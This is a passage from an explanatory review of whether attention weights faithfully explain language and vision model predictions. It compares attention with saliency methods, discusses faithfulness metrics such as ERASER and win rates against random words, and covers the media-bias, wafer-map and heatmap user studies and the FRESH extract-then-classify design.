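where mₜ is the scaled match between query and key before softmax. The first term is the word's contribution to the output. The second comes from softmax: a stronger match draws weight away from the other words, which raises the output if the word's score is above the average f.

They also analysed LIME, which hides random sets of words, fits a linear model to the resulting outputs and uses its coefficients as scores. For long texts, the coefficient is approximately

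1.5(αₜsₜ − αₜ′sₜ′)

where αₜ′ and sₜ′ are the weight and score of the placeholder that replaces a hidden word. Suppose a long review has an output of −0.5, and the placeholder's score is 0. Three of its words might then look like this:

| Word | Attention weight | Match m | Score s | Gradient times input | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.054 | 1 | 0 | 0.027 | 0 |
| "dreadful" | 0.020 | 0 | −4 | −0.080 | −0.12 |
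| "charming" | 0.020 | 0 | 3 | 0.060 | 0.09 |

Attention ranks "the" highest and gives "dreadful" and "charming" equal weight. Both saliency methods rank "dreadful" highest and show that "charming" has the opposite effect.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the saliency methods capture more useful information. In this model they clearly do, but most of the advantage comes from the factor sₜ. Multiplying each attention weight by sₜ would give the word's exact term in the sum, without computing gradients or hiding words. The derivation doesn't carry over directly to deep transformers, where later heads attend to mixtures of words and approximation errors can accumulate.

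### Why agreement is a poor test

If saliency methods are the better tool, we would hope they agree with each other. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten et al., 2022) compared attention with five of them on five datasets, using ordinary attention weights for a BiLSTM and attention rollout for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. One of the five, DeepLIFT, compares the network's activations with those for a baseline input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate Shapley values, building on integrated gradients and DeepLIFT respectively. The table gives the average Kendall's tau for the sentiment of single sentences.

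| Methods compared | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 |

In 2019, rankings from gradients and deletion agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention, which made attention look like the outlier. The BiLSTM column shows the same pattern, but it largely disappears in DistilBERT, where even two approximations of the same Shapley value produce almost unrelated rankings. A low correlation between attention and integrated gradients is therefore very weak evidence against attention in a transformer.

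Neely and colleagues give two further reasons to drop the test. Kendall's tau can be low even when heatmaps look alike. For one sentence, tau averaged 0.01 across all methods, although almost every method highlighted "technically". There may also be no single correct ranking. If two words together reveal a contradiction between two sentences, nothing determines which word should rank higher.

High agreement between attention patterns can also mislead. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared explanations across language models and found that average attention patterns matched closely, but the measured effects of removing inputs did not. Within a model, how the weights were combined mattered more. Rollout was almost uncorrelated with the average or maximum attention (r² of at most 0.054).

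Neely and colleagues suggest asking people whether an explanation fits their intuition for the use at hand. That seems like the wrong test if the goal is faithfulness. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared the words that explanations highlighted in three language models with the words that people annotated. They found no detectable relation between the overlap and scores on a faithfulness test (correlations below 0.04), though with about 400 texts per model they could have missed a small one.

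### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two common faithfulness scores, from a benchmark called ERASER, measure what happens to a prediction when someone removes or isolates the highlighted words. If p(x) is the probability of the predicted class and r is the set of highlighted words, then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a large drop when only the highlighted words remain suggests that they are incomplete.

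Basu and Chakraborty use the example "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model classifies as positive with probability 0.78. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, so sufficiency is 0.06. If deleting those two words from the full text lowered the probability to 0.60, comprehensiveness would be 0.18.

Whether 0.18 is a lot depends on what deleting two other words would do, so Basu and Chakraborty compare each explanation with 50 random sets of the same number of words. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so an uninformative ranking should get about 50%. They also applied ERASER's score to steps of written reasoning from other models. The score disagreed with the random comparison in 53 of 120 cases, and it was the more favourable of the two in 49 of those because removing almost anything had hurt the output.

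Deleting words also leaves fragments such as "gorgeous seductive". Basu and Chakraborty's alternative fills the gaps with words from other texts. In the film example, this lowers the probability from 0.72 to 0.61 and the win rate from 92% to 68%, although the explanation is the same. Replacement keeps the text at its normal length, but the new words can also influence the prediction.

They tested both procedures on seven language models and four tasks, keeping the top 20% of words by attention, averaged over all layers and heads, or by gradient. Switching procedures moved attention across their threshold for positive evidence, a win rate of 55%, in 5 of 28 cases. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on natural language inference:

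| Ranking | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |

Attention does slightly better than random words with deletion but worse with replacement. Other results were stable. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, for example, attention's win rate was about 77% with either procedure. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating the gap between them as uncertainty, which seems right because neither procedure produces the kind of text the model usually gets.

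Some tests weaken each word in proportion to its score instead of removing it. In these tests, a method that spreads its scores widely leaves more of the text intact than one that concentrates them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) rescales the scores so that every method retains the same expected amount of information. Without this rescaling, a method's result can depend on how widely it spreads its scores as well as on how it ranks the words.

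### Media bias and silicon wafers

Two studies from 2026 compare ways of using attention on practical tasks. In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, to recognise biased news sentences. Experts had marked the words responsible for the bias, on average fewer than two tokens per biased sentence. The researchers scored each explanation by the chance that it ranked a marked token above an unmarked one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

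| Model | Last layer, [CLS] row | Rollout | Last layer, weight times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.523 | 0.497 | 0.583 |
| BERT large | 0.554 | 0.515 | 0.621 |
| RoBERTa base | 0.492 | 0.426 | 0.687 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.470 | 0.484 | 0.620 |

Chen and colleagues write that no method consistently dominates, but the gradient-weighted version has the highest average in all four rows. It also comes first in the four models they trained with an extra objective that pulled last-layer attention towards the marked words. The scores vary a lot between sentences, so the smaller gaps between methods may not mean much.

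Surprisingly, that extra objective raised the match between last-layer attention and the marked words in both RoBERTa models but lowered it in both BERT models, from 0.523 to 0.476 in the base version. All of these scores measure plausibility, or agreement with experts, so they can't establish why the gradient helps. It may help because it reduces the score of words whose weight has little effect on the output.

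Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested faithfulness instead. They trained image classifiers to recognise nine patterns on maps of silicon wafers, where each pixel is background, a working chip or a defective one. They then set pixels to zero, starting with those an explanation ranked highest, and plotted the probability of the predicted class as more pixels were removed. The area under this curve is low if the top-ranked pixels mattered to the prediction.

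The vision transformer experiments compared attention with Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from gradients and internal activations, and with RISE, which hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and records the outputs. Some of the tests were repeated on photographs of industrial products. A dash means that no figure is given here for that comparison.

| Ranking | Wafer maps | Product photographs |
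|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Attention rollout | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Last-layer attention from [CLS] | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Random order | 0.48 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.49 | – |

On the wafer maps, rollout clearly beats random order, last-layer attention and Grad-CAM. RISE does better still, though the test is somewhat biased towards it because both set pixels to zero. RISE also takes much more compute than rollout, which needs only one run of the model.

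The result depends heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. With zeros, rollout on the transformer scored better than Grad-CAM on three other networks (0.21 against 0.43 to 0.53). When the researchers blurred the pixels instead, rollout's score rose to 0.69, worse than the best of the other networks (0.56). Jia and colleagues suggest that a small cluster of defects remains visible enough after blurring for the classifier to recognise it.

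Among the four networks' usual explanations, the transformer's rollout had the worst deletion score on the photographs but overlapped most with the actual defects. A map can therefore highlight the defect without ranking pixels by how much the classifier relied on them.

### Where attention does well

The wafer maps suit attention partly because the evidence is often a small cluster. The transformer works with patches of only 4 by 4 pixels, so a map over patches can pick the cluster out, while Grad-CAM works on a much coarser grid in the other networks. When defects covered nearly the whole wafer, rollout lost its lead (0.19, against 0.15 for the best of the others). Background pixels are also zero, so removing a defect by setting its pixels to zero makes more sense than blacking out part of a photograph.

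However, Grad-CAM on the same transformer did no better than random, so fine patches don't fully explain the result. Last-layer attention scored between Grad-CAM and attention combined across layers, which suggests that both the attention weights and combining them across layers helped.

Attention also did well in Basu and Chakraborty's deletion tests. For GPT-2, LFM2, two Llama models and Qwen 2.5, it had a higher win rate than the gradient in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. This reflects the gradient's weakness as much as attention's strength, because the gradient often gave its highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence, while attention picked out words such as "gorgeous".

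Attention's results are more mixed against stronger methods. Basu and Chakraborty measured how much of BERT's prediction the words highlighted by each method preserved. On short film reviews, attention scored 0.40, below integrated gradients (0.49) and LIME (0.62). On long ones, it scored 0.39, above LIME (0.18) and integrated gradients (0.15). For a new task, a small test on the actual model, with random words as a comparison, is a better guide to choosing a method than a general ranking.

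### Whether heatmaps help people

An explanation can also be judged by its utility, which Sun defines as whether it helps users achieve their goals. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested this by randomly assigning 180 people with no background in computer vision to nine groups. All the groups saw a network's classifications of bird photographs, and eight also saw explanations. The participants then predicted which images the network would classify correctly.

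The five groups with heatmaps did not differ significantly from the group with no explanations. People did significantly better with explanations based on concepts, such as stripes, or on what would have to change in the image for a different answer. They also rated those explanations more useful, above 7 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 1.5 to 2.1 for the heatmaps.

The title goes far beyond this. The five heatmaps came from CAM, Grad-CAM, LIME, relevance propagation and SmoothGrad, applied to a convolutional network with no attention heads, so none of them used attention weights. If anything, the study is evidence against the saliency methods that Bastings and Filippova recommend, at least for non-experts looking at images. Loose terminology is common in this area. For example, the systematic review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) used "saliency map", "heatmap"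 and "attention map" as alternative search terms.

There is little evidence on real attention weights. Bastings and Filippova cite a 2019 study in which attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster than ordinary or random attention did. In a study by Pruthi and colleagues, the three raters did not notice that a model relied on gender when its attention maps hid this. A heatmap that highlights the relevant sentence could help people work faster while making them worse at judging the model.

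### Classifiers that get only the highlighted words

Instead of looking for a better ranking, one can build a model that never receives the other words. The joint work of Jain, Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter after their dispute, published in 2020, is such a design, called FRESH. It works in three steps:

1. Train a classifier on full texts and score the words with attention, gradients or another method.
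2. Keep only the highest-scoring part of each text and discard the rest.
3. Train a second classifier on these extracts, and use only its predictions.

The second classifier receives only the extract, so changing any other word can't change its prediction unless the extract also changes. This is true even if the scores in the first step are unfaithful, although bad scores may make the second classifier less accurate.

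The extract doesn't show which of its words mattered, how the classifier combined them, or why the first model chose them. That choice can itself encode the label. If the first model keeps "a" from every positive review and "the" from every negative one, the classifier could be right every time. The highlighted word would be all the classifier received, but the first model would already have classified the review. Bastings and Filippova mention this kind of weakness, noting that such models can guarantee faithful explanations but may be sensitive to "trojans".

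FRESH also replaces the model that someone may have wanted to explain. A hospital that already uses a classifier would learn what the new one received, which could differ from what the old one relied on. For a model not yet built, the guarantee about what it receives may be worth some loss of accuracy, especially if a short extract is usually enough to decide the case.
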